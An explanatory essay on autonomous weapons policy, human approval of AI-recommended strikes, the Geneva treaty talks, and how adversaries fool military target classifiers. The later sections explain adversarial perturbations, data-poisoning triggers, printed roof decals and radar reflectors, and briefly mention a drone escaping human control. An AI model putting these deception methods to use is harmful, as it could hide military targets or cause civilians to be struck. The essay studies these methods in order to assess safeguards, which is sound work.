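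Applied to a military unit, the comparison with dogs means that a handler trains with the machine before a mission, long enough to learn how it usually behaves and what causes it to make mistakes. If it has mistaken tractors for armoured vehicles in training, she keeps it away from farms at harvest time. During the mission she watches it and calls it back if it behaves unusually, even if she doesn't yet know why. Afterwards she answers for what it did, and retrains it or withdraws it from that kind of task.

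Familiarity with a drone's normal behavior is useful against deception. A handler who knows that a drone normally takes several passes to classify a truck may become suspicious when it reports twenty at once. An operator who knows the drone only from labels on a screen would have no reason to be suspicious.

The comparison is weaker when there are many machines or when they change quickly. A handler usually works with one dog, while supporters of autonomy want one person to supervise many drones. A software update can also change overnight how every drone in a unit behaves, much faster than a dog's character changes, and a handler who relies on months of experience with the drones may then misjudge them. Wood accepts that machines and animals differ in important ways. He treats the comparison as a starting point and hopes that people will eventually work with these systems as collaborators.

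### What American and British policy requires

American policy already relies heavily on limits set in advance. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls the revision its first major update. The directive's central requirement is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

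In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. The human judgement required is about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the person need not control it manually. A commander who sets sensible limits before launching an autonomous weapon may have complied even if they cannot contact it again and do not approve any individual attack.

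The directive bans no type of weapon either, although Lawfare, a website on law and national security, says many people believe it does. It determines which weapons need an extra review. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and Congress now requires the department to report any waiver. The directive exempts from the review some supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. The Pentagon has in effect accepted the argument from speed for these weapons.

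Several of the directive's technical rules deal with deception and with limits:

- Testers must check that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- If its way of operating changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again.

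A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons capable of full autonomy fall into this category only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. New orders could let these weapons choose their own targets without any change to the hardware.

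CSIS thinks the Pentagon also applies its definition too narrowly. People look for autonomy in the drone, but the real decision may soon happen in software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones. The wider definition CSIS proposes would bring that software under the same rules. This matters for advance limits because a commander could set careful limits for each drone while another program determines which trucks they are sent to find.

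On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the national security agencies and may change the directive. According to CSIS, it gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements.

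The administration presents speed and control as compatible. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability. CSIS explains that the memorandum treats controllability as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. That fits supervision well enough, but action taken after a bad outcome comes too late to protect the first truck.

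A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a hurried revision would pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. He also raised friendly fire and manipulation by adversaries.

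The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the latest public text. The Pentagon has moved faster on the forces that will use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan for a new command that would reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

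In its 2022 policy on defence AI, the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" and accepted that people can exercise control by setting a system's operating limits in advance, without supervising it in real time. For example, it said, defending a Royal Navy ship against hypersonic missiles might require a system that can open fire faster than a person could react.

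Any policy of this kind depends on people monitoring the systems, and some evidence suggests that the Pentagon has not reliably arranged for this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed 10 officials who were building 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six officials had found risks in using their projects in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage this. The office that helps teach those guidelines had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

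The sample covers only 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects. Not all 10 were weapons, and some were at an early stage. Still, moving the human role from approval to supervision requires knowing who will supervise, and three of the ten officials could not say whether anyone would.

### When the machine does not recognise its target

The main objection to advance limits is that they depend on the machine recognising what it has orders to attack. A drone ordered to "attack only military trucks in this valley" will attack whatever its classifier labels as a military truck. If an enemy can change the label, the drone can hit a lorry carrying flour while following the order exactly.

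A rough calculation shows which limits still help:

*expected false matches = civilian trucks per hour × hours × chance of mistaking one for a target*

Suppose that 30 civilian trucks an hour use the road through the valley, and that the drone normally mistakes 2 per cent of them for military ones, but an enemy who has corrupted its training data can raise this to 50 per cent. The commander could shorten the mission from two hours to 15 minutes, or choose a road closed to civilians that only one civilian truck an hour still uses.

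| Limits on the mission | False matches at 2% | False matches at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Busy road, two hours | 1.2 | 30 |
| Busy road, 15 minutes | 0.15 | about 4 |
| Closed road, two hours | 0.04 | 1 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds generally. Limits on time and place keep the drone away from civilian trucks, so they reduce the harm even when it classifies badly. A limit on weapons also reduces the harm, because a drone with two missiles can destroy at most two trucks, however many it misidentifies. The instruction to attack only military trucks gives much less protection, because it fails when the classifier does.

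Limits on where a drone may operate can fail if it accepts false satellite signals, because it may register its position as inside the permitted area after it has left. An onboard clock is harder for an enemy to interfere with, which is a good reason to give every permission an expiry time. A closed road helps only if it stays closed, so the commander has to find out who actually uses it, preferably from someone who has been there that day.

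Much of the objection does not apply to missile defence because speed and flight path are difficult to fake. A fishing boat cannot travel at 900 metres per second, and an airliner cannot fly 4 metres above the waves. If a ship shoots down an enemy decoy that flies like a missile, it wastes ammunition but kills nobody. Missile defences can still misidentify aircraft, as American Patriot batteries did when they shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. So the captain must keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area, or be ready to switch off the automatic mode when they enter it.

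Supporters of advance limits can also reply that testing will reveal how a weapon fails. CSIS wants the armed forces to analyse missions systematically and learn where each system goes wrong before they extend its autonomy. That would catch recurring faults, but testers can only use the tricks they know about, and an enemy has good reason to save a new one for battle. A supervisor can help when a trick is new if she has an independent source of information. Someone near the road who sees that the first burning truck contained flour could tell her to withdraw the permission before the drone fires its second missile.

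## The case that human approval is not enough

The supervisor who hears about the burning flour truck can stop the second missile because she has independent information, a link to the drone and the authority to use it. Critics of military AI say that many people who approve or supervise attacks lack at least one of these. When one is missing, an army can require a person's approval for every strike and still leave the decision to its software. The critics conclude that states must restrict the weapons themselves and how armed forces use them.

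### How an approval can become empty

Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that analyses drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*. It does not fire, and people validate its targets. Spending five minutes on each of 12,000 targets would take 1,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 25 people. At 20 seconds each, two people could get through the whole list, and the army could still truthfully claim that a person validates every target.

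Ukraine is short of munitions, so its officers may be able to spend longer checking the few targets they plan to attack. An army with plenty of missiles has less reason to be selective. Hehir (2026) points out in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of their 2026 war on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams can check targets at the same time, so this figure doesn't show how long each check took. But a large bombing campaign needs many careful reviewers, and it is tempting to use fewer.

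Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules at the Future of Life Institute, also raises a problem that adding reviewers would not solve. The law requires civilian deaths to be weighed against military gain for each attack separately. A thousand officers could each approve a lawful strike on the same day, and thousands of civilians could die, without anyone deciding that the total was acceptable.

Witnesses took the problem of approval to members of Congress on 16 September 2026. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the official page for the hearing, lists five witnesses:

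- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Klasing and Brown work for organisations that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The warning was a judgement about risk, not a measurement of how often approvals fail, but it has some official support. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that Pentagon investigators looking into the Iran war found excessive reliance on Maven, an AI system made by Palantir, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

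### What control would take

Critics say human approval alone lacks *meaningful human control*, a phrase no treaty defines. Its supporters generally want the person giving approval to understand the system, know enough about the target, have time to decide, and be able to predict what the weapon will do and to refuse.

Someone reviewing a classifier's truck identifications needs to know what can cause it to make mistakes, such as having no combine harvesters in its training pictures, but doesn't need to read its code. Human Rights Watch warns that operators who don't understand how and why a system reaches its conclusions may be unable to scrutinise the targets it recommends.

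The person also needs enough information to disagree with the machine. The user of an autonomous weapon may have very little. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the check. In 20 seconds she can compare a picture with its label, but she can't phone an observer near the road and wait for an answer.

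The formal power to refuse a target can be weak in practice. Hehir describes targeting screens that look like video games, some with high quotas and points that earn a battalion more weapons and resources. A reviewer in such a battalion may reject a doubtful truck, but her unit then forgoes the points. A refusal must also reach the machine in time. Hehir recounts a US Navy test at sea in which a drone escaped human control for only three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain.

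How predictable a weapon's effects are depends more on the weapon than on the person using it. If nobody can tell what a drone will attack, giving its operator more training, time and authority before launch will not make its targets predictable. For this reason, the critics move from demanding better approval to demanding limits on weapons.

Applied strictly, the conditions would rule out some weapons that few people want to ban. The operator of a Phalanx gun, for example, has almost no time to consider each missile. Supporters of meaningful human control therefore have to accept that, for some weapons, a person exercises that control when switching the weapon on and setting its limits. This brings them close to the supporters of advance limits, except that they want the limits in a treaty.

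### What the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and it would restrict the rest. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* reports that the restrictions would limit which targets a weapon may attack, where it operates and how long it stays active, and that users would need an effective way to deactivate it. A ship's automatic gun could remain legal under these rules.

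Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its other proposed ban covers weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, a slightly different test from the ICRC's. For example, an anti-vehicle mine on a closed military road is fairly predictable because it explodes under any heavy vehicle that passes, but nobody can stop the explosion.

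The two organisations want to ban weapons that target people even if the weapons work as designed. One reason is that a machine may not recognise a surrender. Better sensors might eventually fix that, but they would not answer Human Rights Watch's objection that such weapons dehumanise their targets by reducing people to data points. The UN human rights office worries that without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain these weapons more easily. Hehir adds that a machine good enough to tell friend from foe could also hunt down particular people, so more accurate weapons could be more dangerous.

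The proposed bans only partly address the complaint that human approval is not enough. Avengers, Maven, and the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender all help people choose targets. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover this software, and an army could comply by having someone approve a target every 20 seconds.

Some rights groups go further and want states to stop using AI in military targeting altogether, according to a joint statement covered by CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*. That would address the problem of people approving AI-recommended targets in a hurry, but it could also remove software that warns them of a school beside the target.

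### Weapons that an enemy can steer

Deception strengthens the case for a ban because it makes a weapon's behaviour depend partly on the enemy. Take again a drone whose poisoned training data leads it to mistake civilian trucks with a water tank on the roof for military ones. The chance that it misjudges a civilian truck is then:

*chance of error = (1 − q) × e₀ + q × e₁*

Here *q* is the share of civilian trucks that have a tank, *e₀* is the error rate for trucks without one, and *e₁* is the error rate for trucks with one. In an invented example, testers use only trucks without tanks and measure an error rate of 2 per cent, while the rate for trucks with tanks is 90 per cent.

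| Civilian trucks with a water tank | Chance of misjudging a civilian truck |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | about 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 46% |

The testers measured *e₀* correctly, but the commander who launches the drone does not know *e₁*, or even that water tanks matter, because the enemy chose the trigger and kept it secret. The enemy can therefore predict the drone's errors fairly well, while the commander cannot.

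Ukraine warned in a submission to the United Nations that military AI is becoming more vulnerable to manipulation intended to take away its "selective use functionality", which presumably means its ability to attack one thing and spare another. Ukraine has strong military reasons to want more autonomy in its own drones, so the warning was not simply an argument for keeping such weapons out of war.

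The argument can also apply to human gunners, whom nobody proposes to ban, because an enemy can trick them into firing at a canvas decoy truck. One difference is scale, since a trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software, while a hundred gunners are less likely to make the same mistake in the same hour.

It also matters whether a ban applies to unpredictable choices or unpredictable effects. The ICRC's test concerns effects, so even a drone that chooses badly might be acceptable under tight limits on time, place and ammunition. The case for a ban is much stronger if the same drone searches for hours over roads that civilians use.

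### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these proposals for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted its final report. The report contains elements for a possible international instrument but does not settle its legal form, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Three days earlier, Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch, had praised the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the role of humans (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous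 Weapons*, 2026).

The wording on that role was in dispute. A March draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". At that month's session, the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The choice of words matters when an enemy uses deception, because a reviewer who approves a false target after studying a corrupted video feed may have shown judgement, care and good faith, but she did not control the outcome.

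In October the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC says that 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument through the resolution. No state can veto the committee's resolutions, but they are not binding. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules in Geneva the next month. The two figures are hard to compare because the convention has only 128 members and an "instrument" need not be binding.

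The convention's review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

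In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the text changed on the final night. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but his account of the drafts is detailed. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

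The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the text and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

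Al Bayan, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding negotiations because they consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. Løvold adds that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. His lack of instructions explains why he could not compromise that night, but it isn't an argument against a treaty.

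Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Russia and the United States would have no veto in those talks, but they could stay out of the resulting treaty, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

### What opponents of a ban can answer

Both sides agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't follow that new rules are unnecessary, as opponents of a treaty claim. States wrote a protocol against blinding lasers even though general rules against unnecessary suffering already applied to lasers. A new protocol could specify what a commander must know before launching a drone that will choose its own target, which the existing duty to verify targets leaves open.

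National policy is a less secure substitute. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January Pentagon memo appears to drop the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Directive 3000.09 still contains those words, but The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating".

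Michael's own example is a good argument against requiring human approval everywhere. He described a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it separates into decoys and several munitions. Waiting for a person to approve the shot could give the enemy time to release the decoys. The ICRC's proposal could still allow such an interceptor if its effects were predictable and its users kept within the limits.

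The dispute over definitions is harder to resolve. The March wording covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target by itself. If a person does one of those tasks, a government can argue that the weapon falls outside the rules, even if the person does it in two seconds. A definition that covers every system automating any of those tasks may include defences that most states want to keep. "Meaningful" is also hard to define, since one government may accept a button press that another considers worthless.

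Opponents of a ban can also argue that it would lead to more deaths. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government until 2021, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that autonomous weapons could distinguish targets better than people can, and that they could also improve compliance with the law if armed forces designed, tested and used them properly. Heller expects much the same.

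If enemy soldiers are using a farmhouse with a family in the cellar, a ban on weapons that target people would forbid a drone that attacks only those carrying rifles. Shelling the house with artillery might kill everyone inside, but it could still be lawful if the commander expected the harm to the family to be proportionate.

This is a serious objection to banning every weapon that targets people. But the drone saves the family only if it can recognise rifles when the enemy is trying to fool it, and ordinary tests may not show whether it can. It would also have to detect when a soldier puts down his rifle. Even if it did both, an army could send thousands of drones to look for armed men without choosing any particular place, whereas somebody had to choose the farmhouse as the target for the shell. The objection is weaker against restrictions on time and area, which would still allow a commander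 to send one drone to one farmhouse.

Any treaty would also be difficult to enforce. Hehir reports that the Pentagon, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been involved. Foreign inspectors would know even less. According to Common Dreams, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July and killed three civilians. Drones of this type can reportedly strike without a person's final decision, and the wreckage alone may not show whether the software or an operator chose the target.

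A treaty could require armed forces to record what the approver saw, how long she looked and whether she could have stopped the attack. Investigators with access to those records could at least tell a five-minute check from a 20-second one.

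## Can an adversary fool a classifier in ways a person would notice?

A five-minute check is better than a 20-second one only if there is something for the reviewer to find. A drone's software may fail to detect a truck with a garish pattern printed on its roof, while anyone watching the video can still see it. A good canvas decoy can fool the reviewer as well as the classifier. Changes to an image file can be too faint for anyone to see, but the picture still shows the same truck, so a reviewer may notice that the label is wrong even if she can't tell why.

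Unlike data poisoning, all these tricks work at the moment of use, on a classifier whose training data may be perfectly sound.

### Why many small changes add up

A digital picture is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, and a classifier turns the list into scores. An adversary who can nudge every number has thousands of small chances to push a score the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula for choosing the nudges:

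*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)*

- *x* is the original picture, as a list of pixel values, and *x′* is the altered one.
- *L*, the loss, measures how far the classifier's answer is from the correct label. Engineers lower it in training, and the adversary tries to raise it.
- *∇L*, the gradient, gives for each pixel how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
- *sign* keeps only the direction: +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss, and −1 where darkening it does.
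- *ε* (epsilon) is the size of the change to each pixel, which the adversary keeps small.

A very simple classifier might multiply the brightness of each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight and add up the results. It labels the image "military truck" if the total is above zero and "civilian truck" if it is below. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An image of a flour truck scores −2, so the classifier correctly labels it "civilian truck".

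The adversary now adds 0.03 to the brightness of every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.03 from the rest. Each change adds 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to the score. Together, the 10,000 changes add 3, which raises the score from −2 to +1 and changes the label to "military truck". On a camera that records 256 shades, each pixel changes by about eight shades, which most people would struggle to notice.

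Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half of them push the score up and half push it down.

| Pixels in the picture | Chosen changes add | Random changes typically shift the score by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.3 |

A classifier can cope well with a grainy picture and still fail on one that an adversary has altered much less visibly, so engineers who test it with random noise learn little about how it will perform against an adversary.

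*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the general formula. To reverse a linear classifier's score exactly, each pixel must change by twice the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example, that is 4 ÷ 100, or 0.04, and half that change reaches the boundary between the labels. If the weights stay the same size, a picture with more pixels needs a smaller change to each.

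The formula also works on many real classifiers, which are more complex. Goodfellow and colleagues changed one network's label for a photograph by shifting each pixel's value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They also made much larger changes to images of handwritten digits, which people could still read. One network then got 89.4 per cent of the digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A reviewer who relied on low confidence scores to spot errors would have had almost no warning.

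Researchers still disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks can be fooled because they behave too much like the simple classifier above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea and found that, contrary to its prediction, the networks behaved less linearly in the direction of the adversarial change than in random directions. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists several rival explanations, including that classifiers rely on features that predict the right label but are easy to disturb. If that is correct, and people don't use those features, looking more closely at the picture won't help a reviewer find what changed.

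### From the image file to the roof of a truck

To alter pixels directly, an adversary has to intercept the image between the camera and the classifier. Someone who has broken into the drone's computer could do simpler and more damaging things, such as replacing the whole picture. The truck's owners normally control only the truck, so they have to change how it looks and hope the change carries through the camera to the classifier.

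Faint adversarial changes may not work on a real vehicle seen from above. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed patterns for vehicle roofs around three physical limits: a printer can produce only some colours, a vehicle has limited flat surface, and a camera high above loses fine detail. Their decal was two metres wide and had 256 small squares across it. When one camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, it spans about seven squares in width and blends them into one colour. This blending removes faint, pixel-sized changes, so a roof pattern has to be coarse and fairly bold, which also makes it easier for a person to see.

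One decal also has to work from every height and angle and on more than one vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated images. Printable patterns designed separately for each image worked on all 24, while a single printable design for every vehicle worked on 10. Pictures of spectacular failures can therefore mislead if the designer fitted the pattern to that one picture.

In the best-known early physical test, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Any driver would still have recognised the sign, but their classifier labelled it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they filmed from a moving car.

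### Printed patterns seen from the air

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first tests of physical attacks on a detector that uses aerial images, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They knew everything about the car detector they were attacking. They printed patterns on paper, laid some on the roofs of three cars and others on the ground around them, and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone at 60 metres.

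The patterns reduced the detector's scores by about 25 to 80 per cent, according to the results table, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 85. The software ignores any object that scores below a set cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still be detected after a 25 per cent reduction but missed after an 80 per cent one. The effect varied widely even within one car park, where a roof pattern cut the score of a blue car in the shade by 79 per cent and that of a white car in the sun by 25 per cent.

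Patterns on the ground around a car worked better than roof patterns in digital tests on the street scene, but worse in the real street. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt the ground pattern, while a roof pattern moves with the car. Their field figures are the same as those of Du and colleagues, which they credit, so the paper does not provide a second field test.

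The newest test with printed patterns is less worrying. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues found that the attack's success fell steeply with height. The figures below are for a program that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, with the vehicle seen from almost directly overhead.

| Height of the camera | Simulated attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 18% |
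| 40–50 metres | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 4% |

Success also fell as the camera moved away from vertical, from 29 per cent within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees. The decals had almost no effect on four programs that draw boxes around vehicles. Much of the small effect they did have came from having any object of that size on the roof, whatever its pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. The decal never hid a vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, but it did once at closer range.

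The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 21 attempts without a success cannot rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate measured in simulation. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 21 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)²¹, which drops below 5 per cent only when *p* is above 13.3 per cent. However, the paper notes that an earlier printed test, by Hartnett and others, also found such attacks much harder to carry out than previous work had suggested.

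By contrast, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that a detector missed every one of the 18-centimetre printed car models that had camouflage projected onto them. But the test used few images, and projecting camouflage indoors avoids the problems of paint, weather and distance.

All these aerial tests were attempts to hide a vehicle. Hiding an ammunition truck may help the enemy win a battle, but it does not by itself cause an attack on civilians. For that, someone would have to make a flour truck look military to the software, and none of the aerial tests involved this. The stop sign experiment shows that a physical change can make a classifier replace one label with another, but not that this would work on a truck seen from 60 metres up.

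Even a better reviewer cannot catch a hidden truck if the software draws no box around it, because the truck never reaches the list of targets she is checking. Someone watching the full video might spot it at once, but armies use classifiers largely because they have more video than people can watch.

### Boats and radar images

The difference between hiding an object and changing its label also matters at sea. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied cameras that guard ports against uncrewed boats carrying explosives. He digitally added patterns to images of the boats' hulls in 420 test configurations. The patterns hid boats from the software in up to 29 per cent of attempts, and worked less well when the attacker knew less about the software. None of the patterns made the software label a hostile boat as harmless.

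An attacker can get a harmless label more easily by using a boat that looks harmless. Reifschneider notes that Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked ships with fishing boats, and that some carried dummies to make them look crewed. This disguise requires no knowledge of the classifier and can fool a human lookout as well as the classifier.

Disguising attack boats as fishing boats also endangers real fishermen. Once a navy has lost a ship to a disguised boat, its crews have good reason to suspect the next fishing boat they see, and even a careful look at the hull may not settle whether it is real. They may be able to tell from its behaviour, since anyone would notice that a boat turning towards a warship at 40 knots is not acting like a fishing boat.

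Radar images are harder for people to read. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground by combining echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots that most people can't easily interpret. An enemy can add spots with corner reflectors, which are metal plates set at right angles that send radar waves back to their source.

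Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated four reflectors on and near a vehicle without assuming that the attacker knew where the radar would be. The reflectors fooled one target-recognition program in 69.1 per cent of cases when the attacker had full knowledge of the program. They write that nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system and that all the tests in their field were simulations. It is too early to say how well the attack would work against a real aircraft.

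Human review is a weak check here even if the attack turns out to be difficult. Lemeire and colleagues note that an attacker has less need to be subtle because people who use SAR images probably rely on software to interpret them. A reviewer who can't interpret the image wouldn't recognize that four of its bright spots are false.

### When nobody has altered anything

Classifiers also fail without an adversary, when conditions differ from those in training. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021), a Defense One article, describes an experimental program that the Air Force trained on images from a sensor viewing a single missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force switched to a sensor viewing several missiles from almost straight above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported about 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel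 Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

Sending only low-confidence cases to a person would have failed in this test, because the program reported so little uncertainty. A reviewer who knew that the sensor had changed could have distrusted the results before seeing any of them. Unlike looking at a picture, this check takes no time during an attack, but somebody has to tell the reviewer about the new sensor.

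Scharre describes another failure in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the detector from 300 metres away without setting it off, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two giggled as they shuffled along under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. Even a bored sentry would have noticed the moving box and the laughter, but the software had learned to detect people walking.

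Software has improved since then. The detector that Shrestha and colleagues used found the model vehicles in 23 of 24 photographs without a decal, and companies now sell camera systems that classify approaching boats. Neither story describes an attempt to fool a current system, so the stories can't show how often such a system would fail today.

The cause of the failures remains. Whether the simulated decals of 2026 worked still depended on the camera's height and angle. Jatho and Kroll write that training on one kind of distortion, such as rain on the lens, can bring a classifier up to human performance on rain without helping it with dirt or missing parts of a picture. People handle all of these much better. They can also usually tell when a picture is too poor to judge, provided they are shown it.

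### What people see in the altered pictures

That last condition limits an otherwise attractive argument for human checks. The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that adversarial attacks on software generally don't affect people. For example, noise in a picture of a turtle doesn't make a person mistake it for a rifle. He recommended keeping people in or on the loop where possible.

Danks saw the problem in intelligence work, where software sifts far more data than people can look at. Some sensors may pass on only their conclusions and discard the original image. A commander could then read "three military trucks, northern road" with no image to check it against. Danks offered no experiments, but psychologists have tested how people see images made to fool classifiers.

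Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to strange pictures that had fooled it. In the first experiment, each person chose between the machine's label and another picked at random. People chose the machine's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Many of the pictures were patterns that looked like no particular object, yet people could often see why the machine had called one a bagel or a pinwheel.

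Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak, varied greatly from picture to picture, and depended on which other labels people could choose. Someone may prefer "bagel" to "washing machine" for a picture of yellow rings without thinking that it shows a bagel.

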